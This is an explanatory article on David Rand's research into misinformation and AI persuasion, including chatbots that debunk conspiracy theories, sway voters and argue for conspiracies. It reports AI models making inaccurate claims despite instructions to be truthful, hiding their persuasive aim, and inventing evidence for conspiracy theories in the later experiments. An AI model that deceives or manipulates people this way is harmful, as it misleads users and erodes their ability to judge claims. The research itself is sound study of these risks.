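# David G. Rand on AI persuasion and chatbots that reduce conspiracy beliefs

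## Rand's research on misinformation before the chatbot studies

David G. Rand is an American cognitive scientist who studies why people believe and share false claims, and how conversations with AI systems change what people believe. He earned a degree in computational biology at Cornell in 2004 and a doctorate in systems biology at Harvard in 2009. Early in his career, he used experiments and mathematical models to study cooperation, including when people sacrifice something to help or punish others. After some years at Yale, he moved to MIT in 2018, where he became a professor at the Sloan School of Management. He returned to Cornell in 2025 as professor of information science, marketing and psychology. He often works with the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and Thomas Costello. Pennycook has studied fake news with him since both were at Yale, and Costello joined them for the 2024 study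 in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

### Why people believe false claims

Psychologists disagree about why false beliefs persist. Some argue that people hold them to meet a psychological need or to mark membership of a group. Believing in a hidden plot may make a frightening event feel less random, and a discreditable story about the other party is pleasant to believe whether or not it is true. If they are right, facts will mostly fail to change these beliefs, since facts were never the reason for them. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has defended a stronger version, in which thinking makes matters worse because people who reason well use that skill to defend whatever their side already believes.

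Rand and Pennycook argue instead that people often fail to stop and think, or lack good evidence, and that their beliefs would improve with more thought or better evidence. The two accounts make opposite predictions about reflective people, which Pennycook and Rand tested in *Lazy, not biased* (2019) with 3,446 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated the accuracy of real and fabricated headlines laid out like Facebook posts. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

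High scorers were no more likely than others to believe fake headlines that suited their own politics, which contradicts Kahan's version. Among supporters of Hillary Clinton, the correlation between test score and belief in pro-Democratic fake headlines was −0.25 in one study and −0.20 in the other (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation). Among supporters of Donald Trump, the correlations for pro-Republican fake headlines were −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.14. Both groups were also somewhat better at telling real headlines from fake ones when the headlines favored their own side. Rand called falling for fake news "a symptom of cognitive laziness" in MIT Sloan's *When it comes to spotting fake news* (2018).

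That is a strong reading of modest correlations. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about six percent of the variation between people. People who do well on the test may also, for example, know more about politics or read better newspapers. The link between reflection and telling true from false held after adjustment for age, gender, education and conservatism, but researchers can only adjust for what they have measured. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook later provided more direct support by studying deliberation itself. They found that it reduces belief in false headlines but not in true ones.

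The 2019 data on sharing fit this account less well. More reflective people said they were less willing to share any headline, true or false. In the larger of the two studies, reflection had almost no relation to preferring true headlines over false ones when sharing. Judging whether a headline is true seems to be a different activity from deciding whether to share it.

### Accuracy prompts, and how a survey experiment works

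Pennycook and Rand explain the gap by inattention. People scroll quickly past family photographs and jokes, with counts of likes under every post, and whether a story is true may never cross their minds. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, write this as a formula for what a person gets out of sharing a post:

U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂C₂ + … + aₖβₖCₖ

F stands for how false the post is, and each C for some other quality, such as being funny or making the other party look bad. The βs are the person's preferences, so β₁ is how much they dislike sharing falsehoods. Each a is 1 if the person is attending to that quality at the moment and 0 if not, and only a few can be 1 at once. Someone with a large β₁ will still share a false story when a₁ is 0. An accuracy prompt, a brief reminder to consider whether something is true before sharing it, should make a₁ more likely to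 be 1 without changing the preferences. The reminder should have very little effect if people share falsehoods knowingly or because they believe them.

Pennycook, Rand and four colleagues tested this in a 2021 *Nature* paper. According to MIT News' *A remedy for the spread of false news?*, the 1,015 people in the opening survey would consider sharing 37.4 percent of the false headlines that suited their politics but rated only 18.2 percent of such headlines as accurate.

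The next step was a randomized survey experiment, the method behind most of Rand's later work with AI. Researchers recruit people online, and software randomly assigns each person to a treatment group or a control group. The control group goes through a comparison condition without the treatment. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, reflectiveness and even traits that nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. Researchers usually judge this with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Careful teams also preregister their studies, meaning that they publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to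 search for a favorable result afterward.

The experiment had 1,507 participants. The treatment group was first asked whether a single random nonpolitical headline was accurate. Everyone then saw political headlines and indicated which they would share. The control group would share about 33 percent of the true headlines and 28 percent of the false ones, compared with about 34 percent and 22 percent in the treatment group. Two further experiments with other headlines, one of them on a more representative sample, gave the same pattern.

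An effect size measures how large a difference is, rather than how confident researchers are that it exists. The same difference can look quite different depending on the units. A drop from 28 percent to 22 percent is six percentage points, but it is also a 21 percent reduction relative to the control group. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A result of 0.1 SD means that the average moved by a tenth of the typical spread between people, which most psychologists would call small.

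Pennycook and Rand report that asking people how funny or entertaining a headline was, instead of how accurate, did not affect their sharing. The accuracy prompt also did not change how important people said accuracy was to them, as expected if it works on attention (the a's) and not preferences (the β's). In a last experiment, with 710 people, having participants rate every headline for accuracy before deciding whether to share it reduced the share of false headlines they would pass on from about 30 percent to 15. From this the team estimated that inattention explains about half of the sharing of false headlines, honest mistakes a third, and deliberate sharing of falsehoods the remaining 16 percent. A 2023 follow-up reported by MIT News suggests that deciding whether to share a headline can itself impair judgment, since people who were asked about sharing first were 35 percent worse at telling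 true headlines from false ones.

All of these findings rest on what people say they would do in a survey, where they may guess what the researchers hope to see, so the team also ran a trial on Twitter. It set up harmless-looking automated accounts, one of them named CookingBot, and followed users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. The 5,379 people in the trial each received a private message asking whether one nonpolitical headline was accurate. The researchers randomly chose the date each person got the message, so they could compare users who had just received it with users still waiting. In the 24 hours after the message, people shared news from more trustworthy sources. They did not know they were in a study, so they could not have been trying to please the researchers. The trial was too small to show whether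 the improvement lasted longer than a day, and Pennycook and Rand see little reason to expect that it would.

### The replication dispute

Other researchers doubted the size of the effect. In a 2020 experiment, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues had shown people 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. They reported that one prompt nearly tripled sharing discernment, the extent to which people prefer to share true headlines over false ones, from 0.05 SD in the control group to 0.14 in the treatment group. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment following a preregistered plan. They found no significant effect among their first 701 participants (p = 0.67). After adding another 882 people, as the plan required, they found a small effect. Discernment was 0.14 SD with the prompt and 0.10 without it, a 1.4-fold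 increase compared with 2.8-fold in the original. The p-value was 0.017, but the team did not correct it for having looked at the data twice. In an article for general readers, van der Linden and Roozenbeek estimated that a random prompted person had about a 54 percent chance of sharing better than a random control participant, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also noted that the 2020 article did not mention the team's preregistered prediction that prompts would reduce the sharing of false headlines. The 2020 data instead showed more sharing of true headlines. The replication did find the predicted drop in sharing of false headlines, with no significant change for true ones.

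Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, replied by pooling every accuracy-prompt experiment their group had run between 2017 and 2020, published or not. They applied the same analysis to all 20 experiments, which had 26,863 participants in total. With willingness to share measured from 0 to 1, prompts raised discernment, the difference between willingness to share true and false headlines, by 0.038. The paper correctly reports this as a 72 percent increase, but the percentage is large only because discernment in the control group was just 0.053. Willingness to share false headlines fell by 10 percent, and willingness to share true ones did not change significantly.

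The variation within the pooled data is better evidence for the theory than the average effect is. In 15 of the experiments, separate raters judged how accurate each headline seemed. Their ratings correlated at 0.77 with the prompt's effect on sharing, with less believable headlines showing bigger drops. In the eight experiments with attention checks, the prompt had no significant effect on the third of participants who failed most of the checks.

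Pooling all the experiments removes the suspicion that failed ones went unreported, but the evidence still comes from one group and from American samples. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the effect as small and cites a 16-country study in which prompts helped in some countries but not in those where more people believed the misinformation.

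The argument was also about whether accuracy prompts work across party lines. The replication had found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, although the difference between the parties was not itself significant. Rand and van der Linden eventually analyzed the question together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), which covered 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Prompts improved discernment in all 70 versions of the analysis, including among Republicans.

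The effect is probably real and certainly small. It is enough to show that inattention is one cause of sharing falsehoods, and it counts against the idea that partisans cannot be influenced. It does not show that identity is unimportant, and in these same surveys a headline's political slant predicts sharing much better than its truth does.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The experiments so far concern outright falsehoods. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and Rand asked a different question in a 2024 paper in *Science*: how much harm did various kinds of content do to COVID-19 vaccination in the United States? A story can only do damage on a large scale if it changes minds and many people see it, so they defined the impact of a story as

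impact = number of views × change in vaccination intentions per view

and added up the results for each type of content. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) lays out how they filled in the terms. For persuasion, they ran randomized survey experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and then reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. What best predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it implied that the vaccine harms health. Using ratings from ordinary people together with language-processing software, the team then estimated the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of the rollout. Facebook's own data supplied the views.

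Content that fact-checkers had flagged as false was more persuasive per view than unflagged content, but it drew far fewer views. According to VaccineNation, flagged items received 8.7 million of the links' 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent. A single story, which CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, identifies as a *Chicago Tribune* article, drew 54.9 million. Its headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccine and that the authorities were investigating. The flagged items together would have needed to be more than six times as persuasive per view as that story to match its total effect.

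In total, unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts the reduction from unflagged content at 2.3 percentage points, which would make the reduction from flagged misinformation about 0.05 points. The researchers also estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the skeptical content. That estimate deserves more caution than the ratio, because it treats intentions reported just after reading a headline as if they were vaccinations. Both the ratio and the estimate depend on extending results from 130 headlines to 13,206. But people saw so much more of the unflagged content that its total effect would still be larger even if the persuasion estimates had large errors.

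Much of the damaging material was accurate, at least sentence by sentence. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and Rand and others later looked for it in AI systems. Accuracy prompts offer little protection against it, because a reader who asks whether the *Tribune* headline is true will correctly conclude that it is. As Pennycook and Rand acknowledge, the prompts also don't help someone who has considered a false claim and believes it. On the reasoning account, such a reader lacks good evidence, such as how often healthy people die in any given two-week period or what the investigation found. Testing that half of the account meant giving people evidence that answered their own particular reasons. Headline experiments couldn't do this, so Costello, Pennycook and Rand used a chatbot.

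## Experiments in which AI argues against conspiracy theories

People who believe a conspiracy theory often know a lot about it, and they may believe it for different reasons. A rebuttal written for everyone will miss many of those reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that this was why earlier corrections had achieved so little. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can hold a written conversation, could respond to each person's own evidence. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, an outside replication of the paper's analysis, calls this an important advance in method because researchers had mostly had to test corrections with fixed texts. If people hold conspiracy beliefs because of their psychological needs and identity, however, even well-aimed answers should make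 little difference.

### The 2024 *Science* study

Study 1 ran in January 2024 with American adults recruited online to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. The researchers then asked them to describe, in their own words, a theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. The researchers call this theory the focal conspiracy. GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM made by OpenAI, condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). A belief point is one step on this scale. The researchers excluded people from the analysis if they named no real conspiracy theory or rated theirs below 50.

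Software then randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to a debunking dialogue, in which the AI argued against the conspiracy theory they had described. Its instructions were to "very effectively persuade" the person, and they included the person's stated evidence and belief rating. The control group chatted with the same AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Both groups knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants rated the same sentence again right afterward, and the team asked them to rate it again 10 days and two months later.

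Study 2, which ran in February and March, left out the opening list of 15 theories in case it had given participants ideas. It also disabled pasting, so that participants could not easily have another chatbot write their answers.

In the originally published results, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat in Study 1 and by 12.3 points more in Study 2. The 95 percent confidence interval for Study 1 (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) was 13.8 to 19.7. Relative to its starting level, belief among treated participants fell by 21 percent in Study 1 and 19 percent in Study 2, compared with 1 and 3 percent in the control groups. In a supplementary study with less attentive survey-takers, the difference between the dialogue and the control chat was 11 points.

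A 20 percent reduction takes someone who starts at 80 down to 64, which is still closer to "true" than to "false", and someone who starts at 60 down to 48, just on the doubting side. Results also varied widely between participants. In Study 1, 27.4 percent of treated participants ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. So the conversation turned about one believer in four into a doubter, and most of the others kept believing, often with less confidence.

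The effects were 1.15 and 0.79 SD, compared with an average of 0.16 SD across 273 earlier results on conspiracy beliefs. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage. Everyone in the analysis started in the upper half of the scale, so their scores varied less than a general sample's would, and a smaller SD makes the standardized effect larger. Many of the earlier studies also had other aims, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

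The effect's durability is more impressive. Belief in the focal conspiracy did not change significantly between the end of the chat and either follow-up. About a third of participants had dropped out by two months, at nearly the same rate in both groups. When the team assumed that people who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the difference was still 12.7 points. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants lowered their ratings just to please the researchers, since they would have had little reason to do so again two months later.

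Belief also fell among strong believers, though by less. The effect was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4) among those who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, 9.1 points among the tenth of participants most inclined to believe conspiracy theories generally, and 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 election. The needs-and-identity account would roughly predict a smaller effect among people with the most invested, but it does not explain as easily why there was any effect.

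In Study 1, treated participants' belief in theories they had not discussed also fell, by about 3 points, and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. In the control group, it rose slightly. In Study 2, treated participants said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but their willingness to join a protest supporting it did not fall significantly. The researchers also tried to observe behavior directly by offering participants petitions to sign, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote to oppose their theories. Raters judged that only 199 of the 404 petitions opposed the theory, and the researchers dropped the measure, leaving only self-reported outcomes in the analysis.

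A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims, taken from a sample of conversations covering the main types of theory, and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This suggests that the AI rarely made things up, but the sample was small. Even if the claims had been drawn entirely at random, finding none false would be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 2 percent. Checking claims one at a time is also a weak test for paltering, since true statements can mislead by leaving out contrary evidence. In the 1.2 percent of cases where the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, the AI's arguments had no significant effect on belief, though there were too few of these cases to support a firm conclusion.

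Participants volunteered to take surveys for pay and had to pass a short writing test to take part. Costello, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that the results may not apply in other countries or to people active in conspiracy groups.

### The expression of concern and the corrected data

The paper won the annual prize of *Science*'s publisher in February 2026. In June the journal attached an expression of concern, a warning to readers that it is looking into a problem. The notice, which Phelan released for the publisher in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two faults. The authors had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently between the manuscript and the analysis code. An error in merging files had also added extraneous, spliced rows to the public dataset, so other people had trouble reproducing some of the published numbers.

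The accepted manuscript reports 2,190 conspiracy believers in its abstract, but the samples in its methods section, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327.

According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors had reported the problems to the journal the month before. They said a corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and Costello said none of the conclusions would change. *Science* was still evaluating the new analysis at that point.

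Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted the corrected data in the online archive Dryad on September 29, 2026, as an update to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Screening now leaves 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094, the primary analyses include the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. They still report a reduction in conspiracy belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. They also kept the original code's method of calculating uncertainty, which differs from the one described in the manuscript. That choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the size of the estimated effects. A companion package on Zenodo, another archive, contains the code and an itemized list of corrections.

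New experiments are better evidence than a corrected dataset because the old merging error cannot affect them. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth, although the article gives no effect sizes. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that several newer LLMs could also lower belief in conspiracy theories, and could raise it when told to argue for them. The errors were embarrassing for a prizewinning paper, but there is little reason to think they created the effect.

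### Which part of the conversation matters

*Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 participants, tested whether debunking dialogues with GPT-4 Turbo work because of the facts the AI presents or because of its courtesy, patience and attention. It compared eight versions of the dialogue. In some, the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. In others, the AI kept its replies short, or offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief fell in all of these versions, but the effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

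This is good evidence that rapport and attention are not enough, since the AI could still offer both. It is weaker evidence about the role the facts play. The experiment split 1,297 people among eight versions, or about 160 each if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed moderate differences between the versions that worked. Forbidding the AI to mention evidence may also have made for a strange conversation when evidence was the subject of the argument. The researchers also found that reasoning was the only one of the AI's tactics that statistically accounted for belief change, and participants who felt persuaded mostly credited its rational approach. But those tactics were not randomly assigned within a conversation, and people are not always good judges of what persuaded them.

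Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 election. One AI tailored its information to each person's claim, and another tailored its arguments to each person's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. If people held these beliefs mainly to support an identity, one might have expected the appeal to values to work better.

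Still, facts may not be the only way to weaken conspiracy beliefs. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a bot that prompts believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theory. People held the theory with less conviction after talking to it. This fits Rand and Pennycook's broader view, which gives reflection a role alongside evidence, but conflicts with reading *Just the facts* to mean that only counterevidence can work.

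### Does it matter that the messenger is an AI?

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin et al., 2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 955 people, some of whom were led to think that the AI was a human expert. The dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs in both groups. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the size of the belief change did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. This suggests that the arguments themselves persuade people, rather than the chatbot's apparent neutrality or a feeling that losing an argument to a machine is less humiliating than losing to a person.

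Other researchers think that the source's identity matters, though they disagree about whether an AI or a person persuades more. The marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino has found that people argue less with an AI than with a person and are persuaded more. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* found the opposite in an experiment on COVID-19 theories. Its 554 participants either read an LLM's arguments, labeled as coming from a human or an AI, or had an unrelated control experience. Belief fell by 12.9 points under the human label and 7.1 under the AI label, and rose by 0.8 in the control group. The gap of 5.9 points between the labels has a confidence interval of 2.6 to 9.2. The gap was not significant on a yes-or-no measure of whether participants had been converted.

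Participants in the COVID-19 experiment rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for over half of the gap. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI benefited from seeming impartial. The causal order is uncertain, though, because people who have just changed their minds may then see the other party as fairer. The 2024 study offers some evidence that AI is at a disadvantage, since people who trusted generative AI more also changed their beliefs more.

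Tone may also matter. In an interview in the Greek outlet To Vima, Rand described experiments, not yet written up, in which the AI was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. Condescension weakened the effect somewhat when people knew they were talking to an AI, but not when they thought they were talking to an expert.

The AI label probably helps in some settings and hurts in others. The COVID-19 experiment had only about 180 people per label and covered one topic, on which many Americans already distrusted official sources. But in both labeling experiments, the arguments worked whether people thought they came from a person or a machine, so special trust in AI isn't needed to explain the main effect.

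### Antisemitic theories, and theories a few days old

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a hard case for a fact-based method because they are tied to prejudice. In a preregistered experiment, 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory either discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM made by Anthropic, or took part in one of two control conditions. The debunking dialogue substantially reduced belief in the theories, and participants who began with an unfavorable view of Jews came to view them more favorably. In his interview, Rand mentioned one participant whose belief that Jews control the media fell from 89 to 20, a far larger drop than is typical in these studies.

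Theories about very recent events pose a different problem because the AI has little evidence to use yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run within days of the shooting that injured Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run about a week after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analyses covered 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all with conspiratorial views of the event. Some discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini, some read a list of 15 sourced facts, and the rest talked to the AI about cats and dogs.

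The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 6.95 points more than the unrelated chat in the Trump experiment, and by 7.48 in the Kirk experiment. These effects are roughly half the size of the effect in the 2024 study, although the models and the length of the conversations differed. The dialogue lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact list did. Reading the list therefore lowered belief by only about one point more than the unrelated chat, which suggests that facts have very little effect when they do not address a person's own reasons.

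The Trump conversations also suggest that supplying facts may not fully explain how the AI persuades people. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, and the AI relied less on evidence and reasoning than it did with older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked open-ended questions, or urged people to rely on credible sources. The researchers suggest that the beliefs may have been easier to change because people did not yet hold them firmly. The AI also made errors about recent events. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, it wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

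Evidence that the effect carried over to later events is mixed. Two months after the first shooting, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Participants who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about this second attempt. This follow-up included only 270 believers, and the researchers had not preregistered the experiment. In the preregistered Kirk follow-up, they asked about a mass shooting at a Michigan church and found no effect (a difference of 0.5 points, p = 0.75). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, which was barely significant (p = 0.044). After the researchers adjusted for who had come back to take the survey, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

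In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit after the software assigned them to the debunking dialogue, compared with three who quit the unrelated chat and none who quit the fact list. The researchers counted the people who left as unchanged, so their departure did not inflate the main result. But even these people were paid participants who had agreed to take part. Outside a study, a believer has to choose to start the conversation, and Costello and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many entrenched believers were unlikely to do so.

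## Experiments in which AI persuades voters or promotes conspiracy theories

Anyone can instruct an LLM to argue for a different position. Since the debunking experiments, Rand and his colleagues have used much the same method to test whether AI can change how people intend to vote, and whether it can spread conspiracy theories as effectively as it counters them.

### Three national elections

Hause Lin, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues published their election experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued for one of them, then rated their preference again. More than 2,000 Americans took part during the 2024 presidential race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles did the same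 before their countries' 2025 elections. The Canadian bots backed Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish bots backed Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand said the bots shifted American voters by "a couple of percentage points", which he called small but substantially more than campaign ads usually achieve. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, the bots moved supporters of the opposing candidate by up to 10 points. About one in 10 respondents in those two countries said their voting intention had changed, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

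Americans may have changed their views less because they had little left to learn about Harris and Trump. The bots had the most effect on people who knew little about politics, and the largest shift came in a side experiment with 500 people on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Only about a third of the effect on Americans remained after a month, whereas the 2024 debunking effect had held for two months.

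The bots were more persuasive when they argued from facts than when they discussed the candidates' personalities, and less persuasive when they could not use evidence. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the bots did not always follow the researchers' instruction to be truthful. Bots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, whichever model the researchers used. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". The experiments provide stronger evidence of the difference in accuracy than of its cause. The models might have learned less of the good evidence for one side, or there might have been less of it to learn.

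### What makes an AI persuasive

The election experiments did not establish which features of an AI make it persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied those features separately in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a *Science* paper with Rand as a senior author. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political positions with one of 19 LLMs. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

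Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. But among commercial models the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero, because their developers also trained them in different ways after the initial training on text. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that a model a hundred times larger than the leading ones would be only 3.2 points more persuasive.

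They also trained models to persuade. In the more successful method, a second AI, called a reward model, learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading LLM drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for freely available models and 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect.

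Personalization, which many people had feared most, added only 0.4 points in the British experiments. This figure measures the gain from giving the AI a profile of the person, such as age, party and a statement of their views. Even without a profile, the AI could read what the person wrote and respond to it, so it does not seem to need much advance information. The result therefore does not contradict the debunking experiments, in which answers to the person's own reasons worked well and a generic list of facts had almost no effect.

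Software also picked one of eight instructions at random for each conversation. The basic instruction, which only told the AI to be as persuasive as it could, produced a shift of 8.3 points. An instruction to supply many facts and pieces of evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points. Some methods well regarded by political psychologists did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions.

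That is strong evidence that the instruction to use facts makes the AI more persuasive, since the software assigned it at random. The evidence that the facts themselves cause the effect is weaker. An instruction that produces more claims may also change other things, such as how confident or expert the AI sounds, and nobody randomized the number of claims alone.

If making more claims is what persuades people, AI has an advantage over humans, who cannot produce 20 relevant claims in a few minutes. The *Science* paper had suggested that AI might outdo even elite persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this against ordinary survey-takers, winners of a persuasion tournament, and competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

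### The 25-point shift, and the cost in accuracy

The shift of about 25 points often quoted from the *Science* study is an estimate for an AI with every factor set to its most persuasive option, among only those people who initially disagreed with it. The researchers used one part of their data to pick the most persuasive combinations and the rest to measure their effect, which reduces the risk of choosing combinations that did well by chance. In the accepted version of the paper, the effect is 26.1 points for initial opponents and 15.9 for all participants. Opponents have more room to move, so even the average condition shifted them by 15.2 points.

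These most persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of six, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent. The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed one thing at a time. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts raised its claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25 and lowered the share rated accurate from 78 to 62 percent. The newer version was also more persuasive and less accurate than the older one. Rand's explanation to Scientific American was that a bot eventually runs out of good evidence and "has to start grasping at straws".

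On this account, the false claims are a side effect of making so many claims, and do not themselves make the AI more persuasive. The data mostly support this. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that conversations with a larger number of inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, which didn't make it more persuasive, but that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a good test. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness also isn't inevitable, since the training on successful conversations made models about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

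Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have reduced its effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a newer OpenAI model, instructed to supply facts, about 60 issues on which the *Science* study had found large effects. The model moved people by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. The label added little information because almost everyone knew without it that they were talking to an AI. When people saw the label and could also read the model's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

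### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories allow a cleaner test than politics of whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion, because people can reasonably disagree about which way a persuader ought to move them politically. Costello and colleagues, with Rand as the last author, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans and reported them together in July 2026. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. Software then assigned them to a dialogue in which the AI either debunked the theory or argued that it was true, which the team called "bunking". In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

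Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, a difference in size that chance could easily explain. The study had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, because belief had barely changed in such groups before. This doesn't affect the gap of nearly 26 points between the two conditions, but the claim that the two effects are equal assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same.

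The averages don't show that debunking moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved only 7 percent that far. It seems easier to persuade many people that a theory may have some truth to it than to convince them fully. But participants liked the bunking AI better. They rated its arguments stronger (4.1 against 3.8 on a five-point scale) and said it had given them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10). Their trust in AI also rose more after bunking.

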